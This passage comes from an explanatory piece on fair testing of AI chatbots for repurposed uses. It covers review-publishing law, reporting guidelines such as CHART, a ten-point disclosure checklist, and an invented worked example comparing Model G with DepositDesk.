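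A company can take back a voluntary promise, but US law already gives some protection. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard contracts that stop individual customers from publishing reviews or performance assessments, though a testing firm may not be able to rely on it. In 2003 a New York court stopped the antivirus maker Network Associates from using a clause that forbade customers to publish reviews or benchmark results without permission.

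Makers have reasonable concerns about broader protection. They can't easily tell whether 10,000 automated questions come from a researcher or from a competitor that is copying the model. A researcher who tries to get harmful answers looks much like a user who wants them. And a mistaken result can stand for two years, as the Falcon rating did.

These concerns justify limits on copying, on the number of requests and on access to other people's data, but not a ban on publishing results. A law could protect testers who disclose their methods and correct their errors, while letting makers sue over claims that a tester knew were false.

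### Guidance written for AI tests

In 2025 an international group published the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), a reporting guideline for studies of chatbots that give health advice. Its 12 items cover the model and version, the prompts, the route of access, the dates of the queries, how researchers judged the answers, and funding and conflicts of interest. The route of access is worth reporting because it may be one reason the two medical studies disagreed about OpenEvidence.

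RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) more broadly, from test design to documentation. Its intended readers include outside testers, policymakers and the makers of models that pose systemic risks under the EU's AI Act. Two of its subjects, external validity and human uplift studies, are especially relevant to repurposed uses. Uplift studies measure how much a model improves what people can do, and Bean's trial with members of the public was close to one.

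In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST released draft guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models. It covers how to choose a benchmark that suits the objective, run it and report the results. Because it concerns automated tests, it is less useful for claims about what people achieve when they use a chatbot.

CHART has no dedicated item for the maker's documented uses, so a study can follow it and still leave readers unsure whether the maker advertised the tested use or warned against it. None of the three provides a public procedure like AMTSO's, which lets a maker check its product's settings and reply to the results.

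### Ten things to publish

A fair comparison of AI products on a repurposed use would include:

1. The claim in one sentence, and whether it is about a capability, a product, a difference between products or what people should use.
2. The intended use as the maker documents it, with dated quotations from the terms and the marketing.
3. The exact versions, as far as the maker reveals them, and the dates of the test.
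4. The access route, such as an app or a programming interface, with the settings and tools.
5. Results for each product as shipped and with best effort, and roughly how much work went into each set-up.
6. Results in at least two answer formats, or a warning that the tester tried only one.
7. The score of a specialised tool that people would otherwise use for the task, and preferably of people working without AI.
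8. Interests, including who paid, who chose the questions, who consults for a maker or is building a rival product, and which makers withdrew.
9. The test items, with the prompts, answers and marks. If publication would spoil future tests, the tester can release a sample and let an independent person inspect the rest.
10. The notice each maker received and its reply. Makers should see the method and their own product's settings before the test but the questions only afterwards, and they should have no veto.

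Small projects can't do all of this. A journalist with one afternoon may not have time for a best-effort test, but can still report the model version, test date, settings and prompts, and avoid claims that need more evidence.

### Rewriting a headline

Suppose a university group in England tests a general chatbot called Model G against DepositDesk, a tool that answers questions about rental deposits. Both products are invented. The group asks both the same 200 exam-style questions from a tenant's point of view, with lettered answers. Model G gets 80% right and DepositDesk gets 72%, so the group drafts this headline:

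"AI chatbot gives better legal advice than specialist software"

Before publishing, the group works through the checklist. According to its website, DepositDesk is for letting agents. The group invites its maker to check the settings, and the maker points out that the tool treats the user as an agent unless someone switches it to tenant mode. The group repeats the test in free text, and housing advisers mark the answers without knowing which product each came from. It then runs a best-effort version in which DepositDesk is in tenant mode and Model G has web search and a careful prompt.

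| Set-up | Model G | DepositDesk | Model G's lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As shipped, lettered answers | 80% | 72% | 8 (1 to 15) |
| As shipped, free text | 75% | 74% | 1 (−6 to 8) |
| Best effort, free text | 79% | 83% | −4 (−11 to 3) |

(The intervals allow for both products having answered the same questions. They assume that exactly one product was right on 56, 56 and 48 of the 200 questions, respectively.)

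Almost every part of the headline is too broad. "AI chatbot" is one version of one model, and "specialist software" is one tool that its maker sells to a different group of users. "Legal advice" is a set of exam-style questions about deposits, with no tenants involved. "Better" holds only for lettered answers, which few tenants would ask for. A supported headline would be:

"Model G outscores DepositDesk on multiple-choice deposit questions, but not in free text"

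The first paragraph of the press release should give the versions and dates, the best-effort scores and the fact that DepositDesk's maker designed it for letting agents.

DepositDesk's maker might prefer a headline about its four-point lead in the best-effort test, and it can cite that lead in its reply. If it advertises the figure, it should add that the difference could be due to chance.
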